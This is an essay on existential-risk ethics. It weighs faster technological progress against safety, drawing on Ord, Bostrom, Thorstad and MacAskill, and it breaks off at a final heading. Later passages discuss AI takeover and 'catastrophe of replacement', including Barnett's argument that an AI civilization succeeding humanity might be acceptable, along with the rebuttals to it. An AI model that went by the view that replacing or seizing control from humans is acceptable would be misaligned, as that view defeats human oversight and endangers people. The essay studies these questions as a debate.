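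Even a gain of one part in a million may be more than anyone could achieve. Ord guesses that moving the whole world ahead by a full year could take about as much work as everyone now alive does in a year, so that even a very well-chosen project would move it ahead by only days. Improving humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the near future by one part in a million would do about as much good as the full year, and it looks much easier to achieve. The case for putting safety first starts from this comparison.

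### What a safe world has to leave out

Ord sorts the ways humanity could end by whether faster progress would bring them sooner. It would not change when the sun burns out, an asteroid strikes or a supervolcano erupts. It would probably hasten man-made catastrophes such as nuclear war, the premature exhaustion of resources, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence.

In a world without existential risk, no war, engineered virus or invention could end humanity, and these are most of the endings that progress could bring forward. Humanity would then end mainly because of the sun, at a date that progress doesn't change. The fixed-end formula applies in that case, so acceleration is good as long as the last years are better than the present one. This makes speed look very attractive in the thought experiment, but the result doesn't carry over to a world where people can invent something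 that ends humanity.

Removing existential risk is not quite enough, however. A civilization that achieves everything it could and then declines and dies has not lost its potential, so its end is not an existential catastrophe. But if the decline begins at a certain stage of development, reaching that stage a year early makes the civilization end a year early, just as it would if a doomsday weapon arrived at that stage. The favorable result therefore also requires assuming that decline does not come with development.

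The case for arriving sooner also has to rule out some kinds of resource exhaustion. Coal stays in the ground until somebody burns it, so a society that depends on coal runs out sooner if it develops sooner, unless it also learns to use less. But starlight streams away whether or not anybody collects it, so a civilization that lives on starlight faces a fixed deadline, and starting later wastes more of the light without postponing that deadline.

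The fixed-end formula turns negative if the last year is worse than this one, which could easily happen if humanity dwindles before it disappears. If it dwindles because the stars are going out, progress doesn't change when the decline begins. The advance then lasts only until that point, and Ord shows that its value is the difference between life then and life today, which could be very large. If a society instead declines on its own internal schedule, getting ahead replaces a year like this one with an extra year near the low point of the decline.

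### Does impatience rescue the case for speed?

Several people have tried to defend faster progress against this argument. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, an exchange on a website for the progress movement, one reader's first reaction was that Ord gives future value the same weight as present value. The reader was right that the result depends heavily on this assumption. In the 100-year example, the advance with a progress-dependent end loses 1.05 units without discounting. If value is discounted by 1 percent for each year of delay, the same advance gains about 2.2 units, and it breaks even at a rate of only 0.2 percent.

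Many economic models include such a discount, or let progress continue forever so that the missing year at the end never comes. Ord compares the never-ending version to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation receives benefits taken from the next and the debt never comes due. He objects that discounting turns the case for progress into one for "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", which is hard to reconcile with most supporters' belief that progress makes the future better. Some discounting is reasonable because humanity might not survive to enjoy later benefits, but that requires judging the risk, including whether progress changes it.

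### Betting on a fixed end

A more promising defense accepts equal weight for the future and looks at the odds. Let p be the probability that humanity's end is fixed. An advance costs the present year in either case, and with probability p it also gains a final year. The expected change is therefore

p × v(τ) − v(0)

which is positive whenever p is greater than v(0) / v(τ). If final years will be ten times as good as present ones, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end is enough. Ord thinks that this may well be the way to save the case for progress.

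*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, takes this approach. It argues that worlds with a fixed end probably contain far more value, because a civilization that has survived its own inventions is likely to have spread widely, governed itself well and lasted a long time. It concludes that someone unsure which kind of world we live in should act as though the end were fixed. The essay concedes that this would not follow if, for instance, worlds whose end depends on progress were 15 times as likely and fixed-end worlds only ten times as valuable.

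For a one-off advance, that comparison uses the wrong quantity. If the end date depends on progress, the advance loses one year as good as the present, however much the rest of that future is worth. Even at odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end date, the advance is worthwhile in expectation if final years are more than 16 times as good as present ones. The essay therefore understates the case for a one-off advance.

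It is not cautious enough about lasting speed-ups. In the 100-year example, a one-off advance is worth making if the chance of a fixed end is above 9.5 percent. A lasting 1 percent speed-up is worth making only if that chance is above about 54 percent, because it puts part of the entire future at stake. The essay also grants that going faster could make a self-inflicted end more likely, in which case p, the chance of a fixed end, falls as speed rises.

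### Between the two extremes

The date of humanity's end may depend only partly on progress. Suppose a one-year advance brings the end forward by some fraction f of a year. People then lose the present year and gain 1 − f of a final year. In the 100-year example, the advance is worthwhile as long as f is below about 0.9, so it could shorten humanity's time by almost eleven months and still do more good than harm. An advance is harmful only if the end moves nearly in step with progress or the future is not much better than the present. If final years are only twice as good as today's, an advance does more harm than good once it brings the end forward by more than six months.

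An advance might also let humanity skip some danger. Ord points out that if getting a year ahead skips the risk of the coming year, it could be good even though every later risk also arrives a year early. Suppose h is the coming year's hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The advance gives up the value of the present year and saves h times the value of everything after it. In the 100-year example, that later value is about 599 units, so the advance is worthwhile if h is above roughly 0.18 percent. For a much longer future, an almost negligible risk would be enough.

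This extends Christiano's calculation for asteroids to dangers of every kind. It assumes that the danger comes from time spent at a given level of technology. If the danger comes instead from inventing something, arriving sooner doesn't avoid it.

### What the curve is measuring

If the timing of the end depends on progress, whether getting ahead is good also depends on what one thinks makes a future good. In the 100-year example, getting a year ahead lowers total value from 600 to 598.95 but raises the average per year lived from 6.00 to 6.05. Someone who cares about how good life is while it lasts, but not how long it lasts, could welcome the change.

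MacAskill's *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's chapter, argues for considering the future's average value per year separately from its length. The future's total value is the product of the two, and on some serious views, one factor matters much more than the other. For example, length matters less if another civilization would arise after humanity and use the same resources equally well. Hastening humanity's end would then be a smaller loss, and the case against speeding up progress would be weaker.

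The present year might also have negative value. Someone who thinks that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human lives today would see skipping a year as an improvement, even if humanity's end came a year sooner. This is consistent with Ord's analysis, since he counts the skipped year as a loss only if its value is positive. But few supporters of progress would want to defend it by arguing that the world currently does more harm than good.

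### Speed and standing still

Ord recognizes that none of this makes a case for stopping progress. In the 100-year example, a society that stayed at today's level for the century would accumulate 100 units, against 600 with progress. A society that kept progressing would reach 100 units in 36 years, so it would match the static one even if progress then destroyed humanity. But a static society that survived for more than 600 years would accumulate more than a century of progress would.

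Some defenders of progress doubt that any society can stay at the same level for that long. They expect institutions to decay and populations to shrink unless something keeps improving, which would leave people more exposed to every kind of danger. If progress is that fragile, there is a reason to protect it besides reaching the same point a year sooner. Christiano saw little sign of such fragility. He thought technology had advanced almost continuously for about a thousand years, with setbacks but no apparent risk of stalling.

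## Why would safety come before speed if progress is so valuable?

Bostrom's 2003 paper begins with a calculation that seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once. With lifespans of about a century, more than ten trillion people would be born every second, so that many potential lives are lost for each second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

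That is Bostrom's most conservative figure, because it assumes people will still have biological bodies. He estimates a loss of about 10^29 lives a second if computers can run human minds and a civilization uses the energy of every star for computing. On either figure, bringing settlement forward by one second appears to do far more good than any ordinary charity could.

Yet Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". We would lose nearly all of the future in an existential catastrophe, but only a small part of it through delay. On a person-affecting view, he gives speed more weight, since people alive today could die waiting.

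### Ten million years for one percentage point

Suppose that humanity, if it avoids catastrophe, has T good years ahead of it before a fixed end. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by p adds a probability p of getting all those years, which is a gain of p × T. A delay of d years takes away at most d of them. The gain and the loss balance when

d = p × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If our future lasts one billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point makes up for ten million years of delay. Nobody is proposing a delay nearly that long, so Bostrom thinks that even a slight effect on the chance of survival outweighs any effect on timing. If the future is shorter, each percentage point makes up for proportionally less delay.

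| Length of the future if humanity survives | Delay offset by one percentage point of safety | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000001 points |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 points |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.1 points |

A safety measure that delayed technology by 50 years and lowered the risk by one percentage point would be well worth adopting in the first two rows but not worth adopting in the third.

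Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed doesn't depend on the trillions of lives per second, because a larger population increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. Someone who thinks space settlement is a fantasy can therefore accept the ranking, provided they expect people to go on living on Earth for a very long time.

Assuming a fixed end date favors speed, because if the end depends on progress instead, a delay doesn't reduce the number of good years. With discounting at 1 percent a year, however, even an endless future is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years, so one percentage point of safety would offset only one year of delay.

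### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's figure of a billion years assumes that once humanity gets past the present danger, nothing else will soon destroy it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this assumption. He argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for instance, fighting poverty, but his algebra also implies that safety justifies a shorter delay if the assumption is false.

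Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century, forever. Let W be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through this century, gains v and then faces the same prospects again:

W = (1 − r)(v + W), so W = v(1 − r) / r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 percent per century, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent. In general, surviving the present century is worth v + W, which equals v / r, where v is the value of one century, W is the value of the whole future, and r is the risk per century.

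Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to protect. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

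One percentage point is a twentieth of a 20 percent risk, so removing it is worth a delay of a twentieth of a century, or five years, compared with Bostrom's ten million. A one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the century's risk by more than a fifth of a percentage point. But if something will probably wipe humanity out within a few centuries whatever people do now, it makes more sense to try to reach the good years sooner.

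Thorstad checks whether his result depends on every century being equally valuable. If value instead grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth 4.5 of our centuries. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilization spreading steadily through space, the figure is about 60. Both gains are large but not astronomical. The same proportional cut is worth far more when the initial risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 percent, it is worth nearly 50,000 centuries under square growth. In these models, high risk that lasts makes safety work less valuable, even though people often cite high estimates of existential risk as a reason to do it.

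Lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) explains Thorstad's paper plainly, and one reader of it considered an AI that permanently halves a 20 percent risk. This would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine.

Other dangers also reduce the value of working on any single one. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its present level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and on the most favorable of their three models, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. Once Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, or to between $250 and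 $1,000 if the spending lowers biological risk only in the current century. For comparison, he puts the best global health programs at about $100.

The same paper criticizes Bostrom's later claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom gets that figure by multiplying the reduction by 10^16 lives, the number Earth could hold over the next billion years. But if the risk is constant, humanity would need to bring it down to about two in a million per century to have even that tiny chance of lasting a billion years. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 percent that many who worry about these risks estimate for this century. People alive now may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less control over the next ten million centuries.

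### The time of perils

Thorstad finds one assumption that would restore the enormous value: risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level, s. This is a version of an idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations that discover powerful technology and enter a "time of perils", which some survive by setting limits on what anyone may do.

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk again adds f × r to the chance of surviving it. To reach safety, humanity must then get through N − 1 more dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N − 1). The total gain is

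f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) / s

The first term covers the dangerous period and never exceeds one century's value. Any astronomical value must come from the second term, which covers the safe future. Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk, measured in centuries of value, show how quickly that astronomical value can disappear.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
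|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. That person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the danger instead lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

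If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, humanity can expect to last about a billion years once it is safe. One percentage point of safety today would then offset about eight million years of delay, which is close to Bostrom's figure. Bostrom could still rank safety above speed without assuming a time of perils, but his estimate of how much delay safety is worth depends on that assumption.

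Thorstad's 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the hypothesis "probably false", while the later version finds only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so they need some reason to expect the risk to fall rather than rise further.

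Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that they give few details, and tries to supply some. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. That might make existential risk twenty times as important to its government, but even in the middle row of the table, the risk has to fall two-hundredfold. Governments could also give more weight to future generations, though voters would probably vote out a government that was much more patient than they are.

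Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. Thorstad also has doubts about an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety, though he thinks it is one of the best arguments available.

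His paper leaves out the argument that a well-designed AI could keep all the other risks under control, because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in one article. A reader of Harris objected that this argument is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another reader, Wei Dai, asked what could keep causing a 10 percent risk every century forever. A civilization that had discovered nearly everything it could would face few surprises, and could build defenses against the dangers it knew about.

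*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar objection to the assumption that risk stays constant. The British government's Stern Review on climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. A constant rate is a reasonable model for state risk, which accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear weapons ready to launch, but a poor one for transition risk, which humanity faces once, when it develops or adopts a new technology. If superintelligent AI proves safe when it arrives, or turns out to be impossible, people may not have to face that danger every century.

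### How likely does a very long future have to be?

Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, so Thorstad's critics don't need to show that the time of perils is likely. In the example above, a 1 percent chance of reaching lasting safety after two dangerous centuries would make one percentage point worth 80,000 years of delay. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar reply to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

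Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, that the time of perils hypothesis combines four strong claims: existential risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He argues that people can invent endless dramatic stories about the far future, and that most must be false because they contradict one another. For example, he would assign a probability below 10^-100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks such stories deserve a tiny probability until somebody argues for them, and he isn't convinced that the time of perils deserves even 1 in 100,000.

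If the chance that humanity ever becomes safe is 1 in 100,000, a percentage point of safety would still offset about 80 years of delay. At one in a million, it would offset eight years, about as much as it would if risk stayed constant. At 10^-15, another figure Thorstad mentions, the possibility of a long future would add a quarter of a second. Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about what seems implausible before any argument, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. That seems right, and it applies to constant risk too. Someone who is 99.9999 percent sure that humanity will never become safe is also making a strong claim about the far future.

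There are also intermediate cases, in which the risk falls gradually. For the expected future to be very long, the risk per century only has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. That is plausible because a long record of survival is evidence that the risk is low. One reader of Chappell's essay objected that believing in a very long future means accepting absurdly small risks in distant centuries, then withdrew the objection. If the risk is 1 in 5 this century and falls to 1 in 6, 1 in 7 and so on, the expected length of the future has no limit, as the reader noticed. But it grows so slowly that it is only about 5,800 years if Earth or the stars limit the future to a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then offset roughly 70 years of delay, provided that later centuries are no better than earlier ones.

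Another worry is that nobody can predict the effects of their actions so far ahead. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) tests this worry by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, one is public health work that adds 10,000 years of healthy life in poor countries, and the other is research to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. Later events can cancel the benefit of the research, for instance if something else destroys humanity anyway. Tarsney finds that the research looks better for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but on some reasonable views of the world this result depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

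Many people understandably refuse to let such chances decide what they do. Suppose someone keeps accepting a 0.1 percent cut in their chance of survival in return for a life ten times as long. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them they are virtually certain to die at once. Yet ignoring small chances can mean turning down an arbitrarily large benefit to avoid a slight increase in risk. According to another Global Priorities Institute summary, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every theory of rational choice is either reckless in the first way or timid in the second.

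Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities needn't be that small. In a passage that Reflective Altruism quotes, they note that people sensibly wear a helmet for a 35-mile bike ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. They think that a well-spent $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad answers that this estimate covers only ordinary uncertainty about whether the spending works. He says defenders must also multiply in the chances that risk is high now, that it later falls, and that their moral theory is correct.

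This objection is stronger against one person's donation than against a policy that would lower the risk by a percentage point. The case for putting safety before speed doesn't always depend on an astronomically large future. If humanity can expect even 1,000 good years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a decade's delay. But the objection does undermine the idea that the slightest gain in safety justifies almost any delay.

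### What the ranking leaves open

Putting safety ahead of speed doesn't mean putting it ahead of everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which governments could remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5 percent worse. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would accept this trade and lose about 4 percent of the future's expected value. Bad institutions that nobody can remove may do harm for as long as humanity lasts, whereas a short delay in progress loses only a few years.

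The argument shows how much delay a given cut in risk would justify, but not whether any particular delay would produce that cut. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines this problem for superintelligent AI. A delay gives researchers more time to make the AI safe, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that such an AI might remove, such as engineered diseases. Waiting therefore tends to lower total risk only if the danger from AI is large compared with the others. Suppose ten more years of work would make AI one percentage point less likely to cause a catastrophe, while the other dangers together carry a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it arrives. Over those ten years, they would add about two percentage points of risk, so the delay would raise total risk by about one percentage point.

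## Does putting safety first depend on progress being good?

Bostrom ranked safety above speed because he expected technology to make an enormously good future possible. Someone who thinks that new inventions add little to life, or even make it worse, has more reason than Bostrom to accept this ranking, as long as they expect life to remain worth living.

### Safety and delay when progress is worth less

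Suppose that if humanity avoids extinction in the near future, it will last until a fixed date 10,000 years from now. A year like the present one is worth 1 unit. Over the next thousand years, progress steadily changes the value of a year from 1 to some final level, where it stays. Governments are considering a safety measure that would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point and delay progress by ten years.

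The measure gains 1 percent of the value of the whole future. The delay swaps ten years at the final level for ten more years like the present one, so it costs ten times the difference between them. (This slightly overstates the effect of the delay, which makes no difference if humanity dies out anyway.)

| What progress does to life | Final value of a year | Gain from safety | Cost of delay | Net gain |
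|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatly improves it | 10 | 955 | 90 | 865 |
| Improves it somewhat | 2 | 195 | 10 | 185 |
| Adds nothing | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Makes it worse, but still good | 0.5 | 52.5 | −5 | 57.5 |
| Makes it bad | −1 | −90 | −20 | −70 |

Putting safety first is easier to justify when progress is less valuable. If progress greatly improves life, both extinction and delay would be large losses. If progress adds nothing, delay does no harm, but extinction would still end ordinary life, which is about a tenth of the loss in the first case. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify about 106 years of delay if progress greatly improves life, 195 years if it improves life somewhat, and any length of delay if it adds nothing.

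Ord's formula implies that advancing progress is worth only as much as humanity's final years improve on today's, while the value of survival depends on how good the average year will be and how many years there are. If the future is no better than the present, advancing progress is worth nothing, but survival is still worth a lot.

The case for putting safety first requires a long future only if progress is valuable. If humanity had just 1,000 years left and quality of life rose from 1 to 10 over that time, the safety measure would gain 55 units of value but lose 90, so faster progress would be better. If quality of life stayed at 1, the measure would gain 10 units and lose nothing.

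The value of progress affects which safety measures make sense. Someone who thinks progress adds nothing has no reason to develop a dangerous technology, and may prefer a ban to decades of research on making it safe. Safety research appeals mainly to people who want what the technology offers, or who doubt that anyone can stop it.

Ranking safety first fails if life becomes bad, because a better chance of survival is then a better chance of thousands of bad years. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) states the assumption that the future has positive expected value, so raising the chance of survival is good.

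### If the future is bad on balance

Some people reject that assumption because of how they weigh suffering. Magnus Vinding's *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* disputes the idea that some amount of happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, and points out that the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick never argued for it. If no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, a future in which nearly everyone is happy could still be bad, because somebody will almost certainly suffer terribly at some point in 10,000 years.

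People with more ordinary views can also conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free from war and living on a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would trade it for a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better, which suggests that goodness has a limit and this utopia is close to it. Badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems, and if somebody filled them all with suffering, that would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who accepts both intuitions and gives this outcome more than a 1 in 10^22 chance has to conclude that survival is bad in expectation.

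That conclusion depends on a far smaller probability than the ones Thorstad objects to in the case for safety. People who won't base their decisions on tiny chances of a wonderful future can't consistently base them on this smaller chance. A stronger reason for pessimism is that people already cause a great deal of suffering when it suits them.

Readers of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) raised two such worries. One is that wild animals far outnumber people and generally live bad lives, so the world may already be bad on balance. MacAskill replied that wild animals would be a tiny share of any large future population. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so conscious computer programs, if they are possible, could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in this solar system alone.

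The other worry is that people might create those digital minds in order to use them, and treat them as they now treat livestock. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this could make the future really bad. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, doubts that vast numbers of future beings will have lives not worth living, because those who would rather die could end their lives. But a caged hen can't end its life, and a digital mind might not be able to either if its owner doesn't allow it.

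### What pessimists can still accept

Even if the distant future is bad, an extinction event would kill eight billion people who mostly want to live. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) mentions special obligations to people alive today as a reason to work on survival, separate from calculations of long-term value. For someone who simply adds up value, however, these deaths don't justify putting safety first. In the example, the next 40 years are worth about 40 units, so a percentage point of safety protects 0.4 units of present people's lives but lowers the value of the whole future by 90 units. The deaths change the answer only for people who think they owe the living something that doesn't depend on the total.

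Human extinction might not end the suffering either. An engineered virus could kill every human and leave wild animals suffering as before, with nobody left who could help them.

Safety work can also change how good the future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the benefit of any action into two parts, one from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe and one from changing what follows. Applied to extinction, the split is

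change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where P is the chance of survival, K is the value of the future if humanity survives, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. Suppose an action raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent in a world where progress makes life bad. The first part is a loss of 90 units. But if the same action makes the surviving future just 1.3 percent less bad, the second part is a gain of about 95, and the action is worth taking.

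An agreement that stops any one group from seizing power with advanced AI might do both. The paper describes an immortal dictator whom nobody can remove. Such a society could be almost anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wants. Permanent oppression is an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, so a pessimist can put safety first and still care much more about preventing tyranny than extinction.

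### Would a better future matter more than a likelier one?

People who expect a good future can also think its quality deserves more attention than its probability. MacAskill argues this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays Forethought published in August 2025. He multiplies the chance of survival (Surviving, or S) by the quality of the future if we survive (Flourishing, or F). He measures F as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

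On the illustrative figures given earlier (80 percent for survival and 10 percent for quality), removing all the risk would add 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future (20 percent of 10 percent). Making surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent of the remaining 90 percent), which is 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10 to just 12.5 percent would add as much value as removing all the risk.

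The argument depends on that 10 percent, which seems very low for a future that might have no war or poverty. MacAskill compares people today to medieval peasants, who imagined a land of plenty called Cockaigne. The peasants would probably think that people in rich countries now live there, yet those countries have obvious faults that no peasant thought to wish away. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of outcomes. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists ways to miss that range, such as misjudging what makes a life go well, how to treat digital minds, or how to divide the resources of space. For instance, if the best future has a vast number of moderately happy people, a society that prefers a small number of very happy ones could lose nearly all the value without anybody noticing.

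MacAskill also expects the quality of the future to get much less attention than survival, because most people badly want to stay alive but few worry about whether their distant descendants will make a subtle moral mistake. Still, he claims only that work on quality is about as important as work on survival, because nobody yet knows how much can be done to improve quality. His suggestions include preventing coups that use AI, deciding what legal rights AI systems should have, and making rules for settling space.

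One objection is that existential risk is much higher than 20 percent. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails if the risk is very high. But at a 50 percent risk, with quality still at 10 percent, perfecting the future would be worth nine times as much as removing the risk. The two would be equal only at a risk of 90 percent. Some people do put the risk that high. In the written debate published as Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the donor and campaigner Greg Colbourn put the chance that AI wipes out life on Earth this century at about 90 percent unless governments enforce a moratorium.

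A better objection is that the common-sense utopia might be nearly as good as a future can be. F could then be far above 10 percent, and survival would be the larger problem. MacAskill has some sympathy for this objection. In the same debate, he said it seemed wrong to choose a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times the size over a guaranteed ordinary utopia, even though the gamble would be the better choice under a theory that values people in proportion to their numbers.

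The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a different problem in the debate, which is that extinction lasts forever, but an improvement in people's values may fade within a few centuries. For its effects to last, work on quality therefore needs some event that fixes values or institutions permanently, such as the creation of a government whose rules AI systems enforce indefinitely. MacAskill thinks such an event is considerably more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

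Other objections are practical. A reader of *Against Maxipok* expects the United States, China and Russia to find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last. The forum user jackva thinks few projects clearly serve one of these goals rather than the other, which would make the comparison less useful.

None of this supports speeding up progress. Ord shows that raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent increases the expected value of the future by 1.25 percent, as much as making every future year 1.25 percent better. In the example where progress greatly improves life, getting that progress ten years sooner increases expected value by about 0.09 percent. If better values took time to develop, that would also justify some delay. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests slowing the arrival of AI that matches people at most tasks, to give humanity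 more time to think before making irreversible choices.

### If something else takes humanity's place

The comparison so far has assumed that nothing valuable follows human extinction. MacAskill questions this in his supplement. He thinks that if a virus killed all humans but spared other animals, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of space if nobody from Earth did. Mogensen is more doubtful that another species would build a civilization, because human-style culture, in which each generation adds to what the last one learned, may have been an evolutionary accident.

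With AI, the replacement could arrive at the same time as the catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, uses this possibility to argue for faster development in his essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on January 26, 2026.

Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning for a large asteroid, which could kill everyone and prevent intelligent life from ever spreading through space. But an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably remain, and might build a civilization and settle the galaxy itself. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the vast number of future lives in Bostrom's argument would no longer count towards the loss, because somebody would still live them. The risk to those eight billion people then has to be weighed against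 what AI could do for them.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom better medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. That figure is too high, since about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade. One percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, so on a simple count of deaths, Barnett is right to reject the ten-year delay only if faster AI would prevent more than about 13 percent of the deaths in that decade.

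The argument covers only AI that can keep running without people. Tremlett replied that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before machines can run power stations on their own. If the weapon killed everyone, the AI would soon stop working too, and the loss would be as great as Bostrom described.

### Would AI successors be worth anything?

A machine civilization might contain no experience at all. Bostrom calls such a world, full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the worry assumes without justification that brains have a special quality computers can never copy.

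But the objection can hold even if computers can be conscious. In the symposium, Manheim pointed out that nobody knows how to create sentience, and concluded that an AI that took over would most likely lack it. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, added that AI minds could be conscious but very strange. They might experience only brief flashes of feeling, for example, or bursts of agony that stop when people approve of their work. A civilization of such minds could be worth much less than a human one, or be worse than no civilization at all.

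Even a happy machine civilization might be better or worse than a human one. David Denkenberger argued that Barnett's conclusion requires the two to be almost exactly equal in value, because a slight difference would add up to an enormous amount over a long future.

In the earlier example, if progress greatly improves life and AI successors would create nothing of value, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 955 units. If the AI civilization would be 80 percent as good as ours, the same reduction is worth 191 units, still more than the 90 units lost to a ten-year delay. The delay stops being worthwhile only if the AI civilization would be more than about 91 percent as good as ours. If the future lasts a billion years instead of 10,000, a difference in value of one part in a million between the two civilizations is enough to justify the delay.

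Barnett answered that Denkenberger assumed preventing a takeover now would keep humans in charge permanently. If AI will take control eventually anyway, prevention adds only a few more years or centuries of human rule. Denkenberger replied that the stakes would be astronomical even if humans were 99 percent certain to lose control in the end. This is true if the future lasts a billion years but not if it lasts 10,000, because a 1 percent chance of lasting control would then reduce the gain from 955 units to fewer than 10, too little to justify the delay.

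Barnett's position is strongest for someone who has no idea whether people or machines would make better use of the future. Vasco Grilo, another reader, asked whether the dinosaurs would have objected to their extinction, even though it may have helped make room for mammals and eventually people. But humans who keep control can still create AI successors later, once they know more about which minds are conscious and what makes them happy, whereas they couldn't reverse a takeover. This is a reason to expect the human-led future to be better on average, though a weaker one if humans can keep control only briefly.

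### The wrong done to those killed

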